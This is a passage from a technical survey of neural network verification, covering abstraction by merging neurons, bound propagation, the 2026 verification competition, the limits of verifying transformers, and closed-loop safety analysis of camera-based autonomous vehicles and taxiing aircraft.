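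This proves that y never exceeds 9. If the claim is that y never exceeds 7, the verifier reports a violation at a = b = 1, where the merged network outputs 8. This is a false alarm, because the original network outputs 6 there. Refinement splits the merged neuron again, which in this small example restores the original network, and the verifier then proves the claim.

The rule requires a and b to be non-negative. At a = −1 and b = 1, the original network would output 1 and the merged network 0, so the merged network would no longer be an upper bound. Inputs that can be negative have to be shifted first. Later layers don't need this shift because ReLU outputs are never negative.

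Merging also goes wrong if the two neurons move the output in opposite directions, as in relu(a + 2b) − relu(2a + b). To prevent this, Elboher and colleagues first replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies, which keep its incoming connections and divide its outgoing ones among themselves. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value always moves the final output in the same direction. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original. Two neurons may merge only if they are in the same layer, their outgoing weights have the same sign, and they move the output in the same direction. For neurons that lower the output, the merged neuron takes the smaller incoming weights instead. So −relu(a + 2b) − relu(2a + b) becomes −2·relu(a + b), which again is never below the original.

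Repeated merging leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. When a false alarm occurs, the algorithm runs the original and merged networks on the reported input to find the neuron that merging has distorted most. It multiplies each neuron's change in value by the change in each of its incoming weights. In one example, a neuron with the value 4 replaces three with the values 1, 4 and 2. The three neurons' largest products are 9, 0 and 4, so the algorithm splits off the first. The process must end, because enough splits restore the full network.

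Elboher and colleagues tested this on the ACAS Xu networks with an existing verifier, Marabou, and a limit of 20 hours per query. Each query concerned either the advice for distant aircraft or robustness, meaning that a small change to the input does not change the advice.

| Queries | Solved with merging | Solved without | Median time with merging | Median time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties on each network (90) | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
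| Robustness (900) | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

The times cover only queries that both versions solved. Merging made those much faster, but it also left 88 more robustness queries unsolved. The speedup did not always come from a smaller network. For the first group, the abstract networks that settled a query had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310, because the rewriting had copied so many neurons.

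These results are now of historical interest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools each settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu queries in under two minutes each. All three work mainly by bounding the values of neurons.

Some other ways of merging neurons are not sound by themselves. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons whose values are close on every input in a dataset and keeps one of them as a representative. If a and b were equal throughout the data, the two neurons in the example would have equal values there, and merging them would give 2·relu(a + 2b). At a = 1 and b = 0, this gives 2, but the real output is 3, so the merge does not by itself guarantee an upper bound. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons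 with similar bounds and replaces them with an interval that covers their values for every permitted input, which is sound.

### Propagating bounds

Bound propagation leaves the network unchanged and works out what range each value can take. The simplest form passes intervals through the layers. If a and b are between 0 and 1, then a + 2b and 2a + b are both between 0 and 3, so y = relu(a + 2b) + relu(2a + b) is between 0 and 6. This range is exact because the same input, a = b = 1, maximizes both neurons.

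In general, though, intervals lose the relations between neurons, as they did between the two variables of the water tank. Linear relaxation keeps some of those relations. Suppose a network takes a command x between −1 and 2 and limits it to the range from 0 to 1 by computing

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

The network's largest output is 1. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 because it allows the first neuron to be 2 while the second is 0.

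If a neuron's sum s is always positive or always negative, relu(s) is exactly s or exactly 0. Otherwise s lies between some l < 0 and u > 0, and two straight lines enclose the function:

αs ≤ relu(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For the first neuron, the upper line is 2(x + 1)/3. Putting that and the lower line for the second neuron into the formula gives

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1).

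With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side reaches 2 somewhere in the range, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 2/3, x cancels out and the bound is 4/3 everywhere. In a deep network, the verifier works back from the output to the inputs, replacing neurons with bounding lines, until it has a linear function of the inputs whose maximum is easy to calculate. CROWN is a widely used method of this kind, and α-CROWN also uses gradient ascent to search for good values of α.

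A bound of 4/3 proves that y never exceeds 1.5 but not that it never exceeds 1.2. Branch and bound gives a tighter bound by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. If x is at least 0, then relu(x) is x, and choosing α = 1 for the second neuron gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

If a case remains unproved, the verifier splits it again, on another neuron or on the range of an input. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. Splitting neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons whose sign is uncertain, or about 10¹⁵ cases for 50 such neurons. Tighter bounds help by settling more cases early.

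A neuron whose sign is certain is called stable, and it needs no split. If it is stably inactive, a verifier can also delete it. For example, relu(a + b − 3) is always 0 when a and b are at most 1. Deleting such a neuron is a kind of slicing, justified by the bound rather than the dependence graph. Because stable neurons make a proof easier, its difficulty depends on how the network is written. One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from ReluSplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it into an equivalent one with fewer stable neurons.

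### What the theoretical limits cover

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete when the weights are rational and the property consists of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs. The problem is in NP because, once the active neurons are specified, the network is linear, and an efficient algorithm can check whether it has a counterexample with that pattern.

The other half follows from encoding 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem, as a network with one hidden layer. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark built this way. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable. The clause "p or not q or r" fails only if p = 0, q = 1 and r = 0, so a neuron that computes relu(q − p − r) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all such neurons, so it equals 1 only if every clause holds.

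An input could also be a fraction, which has no meaning in the logic problem. For each input x, two more neurons are therefore used to compute relu(x) − relu(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these values over all inputs. The formula can then be true exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network needs c + 2v hidden neurons.

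So no algorithm can verify all such networks quickly unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, which few people expect. This limit concerns the worst case, and four tools in the 2026 competition settled all 100 networks in that benchmark, the largest of which encoded formulas with 100 variables. The NP-completeness result also concerns networks built from linear pieces, and the first half of the argument does not work for networks that use exponentials, as transformers do.

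The barrier for convex relaxation applies to a narrower class of methods. In the example with the limited command, suppose that each neuron's output may lie anywhere in the triangle between relu(s) and its upper line. At x = 1, the first neuron's output may then be 4/3 while the second's is 0. A method that relaxes each neuron separately in this way, without splitting into cases, therefore cannot prove a bound below 4/3, whichever lines it chooses.

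In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) spent over 22 years of processor time calculating the best bounds that any method in this class could achieve for ReLU networks that classify small images. These bounds did little to close the gap between what existing fast verifiers could prove and what an attack could refute. They conclude that the results suggest an inherent barrier, though this part of the paper is experimental and doesn't prove that one exists.

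Branch and bound is outside the class, and so are methods that relax several neurons together. A tighter relaxation is possible even for a single neuron. The triangle for relu(a + b − 1) uses only the range of a + b − 1, from −1 to 1, and allows the output 1/2 at a = 1 and b = 0. But if a and b are between 0 and 1, the output can't exceed either of them, so it must be 0 when b = 0. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses tighter inequalities for single neurons, and its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible algorithm subject to the barrier.

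The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting into cases helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 544 claims in the main track. The winner proved 1,982 using the same kinds of bounds, plus branch and bound and other refinements. Some of the difference is probably due to networks that SuperSimple could not process at all.

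A more encouraging theorem about interval analysis extends the classic result that neural networks can approximate any reasonable function. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), researchers showed that some network approximates the function in a way that makes intervals precise enough to verify the network. The theorem is of little use for verifying a trained network, because training will not usually produce the network it describes, and the known construction is likely to be exponentially large.

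### The 2026 competition

The competition's organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns points by proving the property or finding a real counterexample, and loses 15 times as many for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 benchmarks.

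The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence get the right label | 1,080 | 100% |
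| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten properties of the turning advice | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label | 200 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | Same | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 values in an image do not change its label | 18 | 100% |

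Almost a third of the problems came from the sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's overall share falls to 90.9%. The designers of the two larger image benchmarks and the transformer benchmark removed problems that basic bound propagation could already solve, so the shares for individual benchmarks are not estimates of how often a proof would succeed on a random image.

VGG-16 shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The number of neurons with an uncertain sign matters more, and that depends on how much the input may change and how the network was trained. Some researchers train networks specifically to be easy to verify, which makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten categories, one of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly and was provably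 robust on 66.0%, for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For changes of up to 8/255, which are still small, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly and was provably robust on 35.5%.

A tool can also give wrong answers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a claimed proof means trusting the tool. In the main track, the judges marked 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as incorrect, and one of α,β-CROWN's, which came from a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, compared with the winner's 123. This result calls for caution because ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, and this benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof, since its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples.

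The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and the judges found no errors in its answers. Two people built it in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. Building a verifier this way makes independent checking more important. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that a separate program can check as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Many of the algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the software and the order of operations. When a network runs, its output may therefore slightly exceed a limit that it was proved to stay just below. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

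### Transformers

The vision transformers were the smallest networks in the competition's image benchmarks, but the hardest in the table. They have two or three layers and about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, and they classify images into ten categories with about 60% accuracy. Although their designers made them small on purpose, the competition's winner failed on more than a third of the problems involving them.

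Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use an operation called attention, in which each position in the input takes a weighted average of information from other positions. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) identifies two sources of difficulty. Attention multiplies two uncertain quantities to score how relevant one position is to another, and it then uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1.

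Both are hard to bound one operation at a time. If a number lies between −1 and 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. Similarly, if two positions each have a score between −1 and 1, either weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both positions hold the value 1, their weighted average is exactly 1 because the weights sum to 1, but bounding the weights separately allows anything from 0.24 to 1.76.

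Such errors grow quickly in a real model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) examines 132 parts of the computation in one block of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and considers the remainder left after a linear approximation for small changes to the input. The analysis predicts that bounding each operation separately overestimates this remainder by a median factor of 140, and CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times looser still. More precise certificates took a median of 10 to 22 seconds per part, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN.

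The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. By 2025, large language models with published weights had reached about a trillion parameters, around 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Companies generally do not publish the sizes of the leading closed models.

A few recent papers prove narrow claims about language models of GPT-2's size. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies that a model closes quotation marks correctly on a declared set of inputs. The proof covers a specially constructed replacement for part of the model, not the original mechanism, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside the declared set. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops certificates for small neighbourhoods of an input, aimed at GPT-2 and a much smaller model.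 *BlockCert* (2025) relies partly on errors measured on test prompts and explicitly does not claim a guarantee for all inputs. Work on larger models continues, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper about an abstraction for large GPT models.

The inputs are a further problem. A prompt is a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A verifier that analyzes the model's internals can avoid this, but it still needs a compact description of the prompts that the claim covers. A small box around one image is such a description, but it is much harder to describe all the ways somebody might ask for dangerous instructions.

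### From a network's outputs to safety

The competition's sentence classifiers show how much a proof can leave out. Their task includes recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate, unverified language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the verified network, with a single hidden layer, then classifies. To define the property, the designers generated variations on a sentence, converted them all to numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them. The proof covers every point in the box, but not rewordings that the language model places outside it.

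Proving that a network's outputs are correct does not prove that the machine it guides will move safely. For example, a proof that ACAS Xu gives the right advice about distant aircraft does not show that two aircraft will never collide. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2019) call properties that only relate inputs to output ranges "simplistic", because these properties do not capture the safety of the physical system.

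One way round this is to turn the whole control loop into a network. Another competition benchmark joins a neural controller for a drone to a second network that approximates the drone's motion. The property to prove is that a quantity V, also computed by a network, keeps falling as the drone settles towards its resting point. This kind of certificate replaces a grid, and here a network verifier can check it. Two tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12, while the next best settled nine. The proofs hold for the approximate motion, so applying them to the real drone still requires a bound on the approximation error.

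This works because the controller reads only a few numbers, such as position and speed. If it reads a sensor image instead, the loop also has to include a model of how the image depends on the machine's position. Sun and colleagues did this for a robot with a laser scanner by dividing the floor into regions within which each distance reading is a linear function of the robot's position. The geometry of the walls and obstacles determines those readings, but no comparably simple formula gives the pixels of a camera image.

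## Replacing a perception network by a model of its errors

A network verifier needs a property to prove, but it is often impossible to specify one for a network that reads camera images. A pedestrian, for example, has no definition in terms of pixels. Safety is much easier to specify for the whole car, which must not hit anyone. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about lanes. It is clear what it means for a car to stay in a lane, even though nobody can define a lane as a pattern of brightness.

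One answer is to state the property for the closed loop and treat the camera and the network as a single component. In each cycle, the camera turns the true state of the car into an image, and the network turns the image into an estimate of that state. The controller uses the estimate to choose a command, and the command moves the car to a new true state. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) recommends grouping the camera with the network because the image that passes between them may consist of 150,528 numbers. The combined component takes in a position and a heading and outputs estimates of both. Its task is also easy to specify, since the estimates should be close to the true values. For the pedestrian, the estimated distance should be close to the real distance, which can be checked with a tape measure.

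The verifier then replaces this component with an error model, which maps each true state to the estimates the network might give, or to their probabilities. The size of the error model doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the method works for networks far too large for the bounding methods of the previous section, but nobody can prove the error model correct. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain that a network verifier cannot do so because the claim that the error model is correct concerns the true state behind an image, which is not one of the network's inputs.

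### Error sets derived from the safety requirement

A verifier can begin by asking how wrong the network may be before the loop becomes unsafe. Suppose a car is d metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller moves it back by half the estimated distance z, so that

d' = d − 0.5z.

The car must never get further from the centre. If d is 1, the new distance lies between −1 and 1 whenever z is between 0 and 4, so an error of up to a metre in either direction is harmless. If d is 0.1, the network may be wrong by at most 0.1 metres. In general, the permitted error is |d|.

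Hsieh and colleagues automate this calculation for more realistic controllers. Their method divides the car's states into cells and handles each cell in three steps:

1. A linear regression on sample images predicts the network's estimate from the true value. This gives the centre of the error set and allows for any consistent bias, such as a network that always places the car too far to the left.
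2. An optimiser finds the smallest distance from that centre to an estimate that would make the car break the requirement, for any state in the cell. The error set is a ball with a radius just below this distance.
3. CBMC, a model checker for C programs, checks the code of the controller and the vehicle model, with the network replaced by a function that may return anything in the error set.

The sample images affect only the centre of each error set. The radius comes from the requirement, the controller and the vehicle, so the loop is safe by construction when the error sets replace the network. Hsieh and colleagues test separately whether the real network's output stays inside the sets, and they call the share of test images on which it does the precision. Unless the output always stays inside, the model is not a sound abstraction and the proof does not apply to the car.

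The first test of the method used a simulated electric car that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the lane's centre, pointing at most 15 degrees off, and must stay within two metres of the centre. The requirement was that a combined measure of distance and heading error never increases. The states were divided into cells, each tested with at least 300 images from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With 160 cells, several had a precision above 90%. Precision was lower with coarser divisions and higher when the tests used only two-lane roads.

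Precision was very low in a band of cells running through the middle of the state space. The example above shows why: the permitted error shrinks to nothing as d approaches 0, and no network is perfect. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem near the origin, since the car is then centred and well aligned. But the band also includes states where the car is off centre and already heading back, and a proof by induction has to cover every state. It would be better to change the requirement. If the car in the example only has to stay within two metres of the centre, the permitted error is 4 − |d|, which is never less than two metres. (A real car needs more than this, because it can be inside its lane and pointing out of it.)

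The second case was a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. It hits the plants if it is more than 22.8 centimetres off centre, and its network becomes unreliable when the robot is turned more than 30 degrees. Simulated fields with corn at three growth stages and tobacco at two gave the same pattern, with better precision for smaller cells and a gap in the middle.

Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe. They sampled states uniformly, but a car with a good controller spends most of its time near the centre, where precision is lowest. The proof doesn't cover estimates outside the set, but they aren't necessarily dangerous. Still, 90% precision at ten images a second would leave about one image a second uncovered.

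### Error rates from a confusion matrix

If a network sometimes makes errors that no useful set can include, verification can account for how often it makes them. Developers already record this in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network assigns images of each true class to each possible class.

Suppose a plane is rolling along a runway, and its position is left, centre or right. The developers test the network on 100 images from each position.

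| True position | Estimated left | Estimated centre | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 80 | 18 | 2 |
| Centre | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Right | 2 | 18 | 80 |

The controller steers one position to the right if the estimate is "left", one to the left if it is "right", and otherwise goes straight. Dividing each row by 100 gives the probabilities of the estimates, and therefore of the plane's next move. From the centre, the plane stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to one side with probability 0.1. From either side, it returns to the centre with probability 0.8 and stays there with probability 0.18. With probability 0.02, the estimate is the opposite side, and the controller steers the plane off the runway.

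Let c be the probability that the plane is in the centre and s the probability that it is at one side. One step changes them to

c' = 0.9c + 0.8s
s' = 0.1c + 0.18s

and adds 0.02s to the probability that the plane has left the runway. If it starts in the centre, s is 0.1 after one step, so the probability of having left is 0.002 after two. It reaches 1.9% after ten steps and 19% after 100.

Such a model is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a larger one for an experimental Boeing system that guides planes along taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. The plane must stay within eight metres of the line and turn no more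 than 35 degrees away from it.

They divided the distance into five classes and the heading into three, and ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. Of the 7,035 images in which the plane was heading straight, the network classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as turned left and 148 as turned right. The model therefore gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. PRISM, a model checker for Markov chains, then calculated the probability of breaking each safety limit. For a run of 30 steps, one calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

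Under the published probabilities, the modelled plane moves rather erratically. Multiplying them out gives a 39% chance that the controller turns the plane at the next step even when it is centred and heading straight. The chance that it exceeds the heading limit within the first two steps is about 1%. These figures describe a coarse model and are not forecasts for a real aircraft. TaxiNet's average position error is about 1.2 metres, and a position class is about three metres wide on average. A small error near a boundary can therefore put the plane in the wrong class, and in the model the controller may respond by moving it a whole class sideways.

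This method is attractive mainly because it calculates the probability of a rare accident from errors, such as misread images, that are common enough to count in an afternoon. Road testing would take far longer. Hsieh cites an estimate that an autonomous car would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to show that it matches the record of human drivers, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

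### Assumptions derived from the rest of the system

An error model can also be built without any images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, work out from the controller and the plane alone which sequences of estimates are safe. The result is the weakest assumption: if a network satisfies it, the system is safe, and it excludes no network that would keep the system safe. Their algorithm has four steps:

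1. Combine the models of the controller and the plane, and let the estimate be anything at every step.
2. Hide every event except those that a monitor or tester could observe. If the same observed sequence might or might not have led to an error, count it as an error.
3. Add the sequences that the system never produces, since there is no reason to forbid them.
4. Delete every transition to an error. What remains is the assumption.

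For the taxiing system, the method uses three classes for position and three for heading, which gives nine possible estimates. The model checker found no errors when the estimates were always right, so only perception could cause a failure.

Suppose the plane is at the right edge of the taxiway and turned to the right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning further right would break the heading limit, so the controller has to turn left. It turns left for three of the nine estimates: "right edge, turned right", "right edge, straight" and "centre, turned right". Two of these are wrong but harmless. The algorithm can turn these three estimates into a test for the network, which passes on an image from this position if it gives any of them. This is fairer than requiring the exact class, because the network fails only for errors that matter to the plane's safety.

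The assumptions are small. With three position classes, the controller and plane have 99 states and the assumption has seven. With 101 position classes, they have 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the algorithm takes 82 seconds.

No one can prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption in all weathers, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking it with a monitor while the plane is moving. The monitor has no access to the plane's true position, so they derived a version of the assumption that mentions only the network's estimates of it. The monitor follows the sequence of estimates and stops the plane before one can lead to an error. They confirmed with PRISM that the model with the monitor never breaks either safety limit, however bad the network is.

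The guarantee depends on how predictable the plane is in the published model. Each command moves the plane in exactly one way, and the monitor includes the rule that turns each estimate into a command. The seven states of the assumption correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the plane can reach from its starting point. In effect, the monitor calculates where the plane must be from the commands given so far. If a real plane slips on a wet surface or starts a few metres from where it should, the monitor tracks the wrong position and the guarantee no longer applies.

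The monitor also stops the plane too often for long journeys. The probability that it has intervened tends towards 1 as the journey gets longer. This probability rises much more slowly for a more accurate network, so developers can at least use it to compare networks.

### Whether the sample represents real conditions

As Păsăreanu and colleagues state, the calculation based on the confusion matrix assumes that the distribution of images does not change over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. If the plane taxis at dusk and most of the test images show midday, the probability that PRISM calculates will be wrong for the plane, even though it follows correctly from the model.

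*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate error model for each. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. In the dark, it classified a plane that was centred and straight as turned to one side more often (621 images) than as straight (499), and errors this common in one direction don't average out.

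The table shows the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps for a plane that has a probability of at least 0.9 of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| All images pooled in one model | 0.307 |

If the separate models are correct, the pooled model overstates the danger in bright light tenfold and gives little more than half the correct figure for the dark. Nothing in the pooled calculation would have revealed these errors.

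In a talk titled *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu answered the objection that the data might not be representative by saying that the analysis covers the average case and that a system should be safe at least in that case. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a system that fails it needs more work. But passing it is little evidence that the system is safe on a particular night, which a certifier would want to know.

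Splitting the data is a better reply. Mitra and colleagues describe object-detector confusion matrices divided by distance, which other researchers have used to analyse a car approaching a pedestrian. This makes sense if a detector is more likely to miss someone far away. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. Suppose that, whatever the lighting, each stretch of the journey has an error probability of at most ε from any permitted starting distribution, and that the distribution of planes that get through without an error is also permitted. Then the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 1%, the bound for ten stretches is 9.6%, in any order of light and dark.

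The rule has to use the ε of the worst condition, so the bound is of little use if the network performs as badly in any condition as TaxiNet does in the dark. Someone must also anticipate each condition and collect images of it. Every split leaves fewer images per row. Five positions, three headings and two kinds of lighting make 30 rows, which average about 370 of the 11,108 images each.

Confidence intervals show how much uncertainty comes from using a small number of images. In the runway example, the 2% chance of reporting the wrong side is an estimate based on two errors in 100 images. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so the chance of leaving the runway within two steps could be from 0.02% to 0.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated such intervals for the taxiing system with a tool called FACT. Within two hours, FACT could not complete the analysis for horizons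 longer than four steps, whereas PRISM, using single estimates instead of intervals, handled 30 steps almost instantly.

When calculating the intervals, they also ignored every error that had not occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet never reported that the plane was on the right in any of the 398 images from the far left of the taxiway. Such an error could steer the plane off the edge, and its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the same level of confidence. Dangerous errors often have the fewest observations, which weakens the argument that this method only requires counting common events. Confidence intervals also don't account for conditions missing from the sample.

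Păsăreanu and colleagues also used a run-time guard, which checks the values of certain neurons as the network processes each image and rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images. On those, TaxiNet classified the heading correctly 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the position 66% of the time, up from 62%. The calculated probability of an error fell as a result.

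The gain in accuracy is modest, and the guard has the same weakness as the model. The researchers chose it and measured its effect using data, so nobody knows how well it recognises mistakes in conditions unlike those in the data. Pasareanu suggests adding detectors for unfamiliar images and robustness checks against images altered to mislead the network. Both are sensible, but the detectors have their own error rates, which developers must also estimate from samples.

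### Errors that persist

Even a representative sample would not be enough, because a confusion matrix counts results for individual images, while the network on a plane processes a sequence of them. The Markov chain draws a new estimate at every step as if the network's last mistake had no bearing on its next one. But successive images show almost the same scene, so a skid mark that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next.

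This can make a large difference in the runway example. Suppose that on 2% of journeys glare makes the network output "right" for every image, and on another 2% it outputs "left" for every image. On the remaining journeys it makes only milder errors, never mistaking one side for the other. With suitable rates for the milder errors, images sampled from many journeys give exactly the confusion matrix above.

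The plane leaves the runway at the second step of every journey with glare, and never leaves it on other journeys. The true probability of leaving is therefore 4% after two steps and still 4% after 100. The Markov chain gives 0.2% and 19%, so it underestimates the probability by a factor of twenty for the short run and overestimates it by a factor of almost five for the long one. Collecting more images would not help, because the matrix is already exact.

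The same problem affects run-time guards. In the model of the taxiing system, the plane takes another picture whenever the guard rejects one, and stops after ten rejections in a row. If each picture has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten in a row will happen about three times in 100 million. But if the sun is shining into the lens, the guard may well reject all ten. It is worse if the guard doesn't detect the glare, because it then accepts one wrong estimate after another.

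Persistence can also make a system safer than it appears in the model. Hsieh points out that physical systems change smoothly, so a control loop may tolerate an occasional misreading that would count as a failure for the network alone. For example, a controller could ignore an estimate that puts the plane six metres from where it was a tenth of a second ago. To allow for this, a model has to include the recent past in its states, and developers then need test sequences of images instead of separate images.

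Watson and colleagues partly address this problem by keeping the lighting the same for 20 steps at a time in their model. They also count errors in position and heading together, whereas the earlier study treated them as independent. Within each 20-step period, however, their model still draws each estimate independently of the last. The worst-case error sets avoid the problem as long as the network's estimates stay inside them, because the proof allows any sequence of such estimates, including one that repeats the same error for ever.

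Mitra and colleagues list the lack of memory in these models as an open problem and warn that the guarantees hold only within a narrow range of operating conditions. Some researchers therefore search for the range itself. For an automated landing system, they started with a wide range of lighting and sun angles and narrowed it until they had an error model that fitted the data and was strong enough to prove the landing safe. The resulting claim is more accurate than a general one, but somebody has to check before each landing that the conditions are in range.

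Developers also retrain their networks as new data come in, and each new version needs a new error model. Recalculating the probabilities is quick, but collecting the images takes much more work because every one needs a label with the true state. A simulator provides these labels automatically, while on a real taxiway someone has to measure the plane's position by other means. TaxiNet was trained and tested in the X-Plane flight simulator, so its error rates may describe a simulated taxiway better than a real one.

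## Searching for an abstraction automatically

In most of the examples so far, a person had to think of the abstraction: parity for the counter, the quantities p and q for the water tank, the error model for the camera. Software can also search for one. Some methods start with an abstraction that is far too coarse and use its false alarms to improve it. Others take a candidate from a trained network, a language model or an analysis of how a network works. Any of these methods can produce a bad candidate, so the soundness of the proof depends on the procedure that checks the candidate.

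### Refinement from counterexamples

The method that Clarke and colleagues published in 2000, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, has four steps:

1. Build a coarse but sound abstraction.
2. Run a model checker on it. If no abstract run reaches a bad state, the property holds for the system and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the concrete system. If the system can follow it, the violation is real and the search ends.
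4. If the system cannot follow it, add enough detail to the abstraction to rule out this false alarm, and return to step 2.

In the program below, a driver asks for a speed d, the program caps it at a limit, and the car reaches the capped speed one step later. The claim is that the speed never exceeds 50.

```
speed = 0
target = 0
limit = 40
repeat for ever:
    assert speed <= 50
    d = input()
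    speed, target = target, min(d, limit)
```

Predicate abstraction, which Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013) describe in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, is a common choice for such programs. It records only whether each condition on a list is true. Here the list starts with one condition, speed ≤ 50.

That condition is true at the start, but the abstraction does not track the target, so the target could be 80 and the condition can become false in one step. The checker therefore reports a run in which the car is too fast after one step. The real program cannot follow this run, because its target starts at 0.

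The method rules out the false alarm by calculating a weakest precondition, the largest set of states from which a step always leads to a speed of at most 50. The new speed equals the old target, so these are the states with target ≤ 50. The method then adds that condition to the list.

In the second round, the car can no longer be too fast after one step. But the target can exceed 50, because the abstraction doesn't track the limit, and the speed follows one step later. The real program cannot follow this run either, since its target never exceeds 40. The driver may ask for any speed, so the next target is guaranteed to be at most 50 only if limit ≤ 50. The method adds this third condition.

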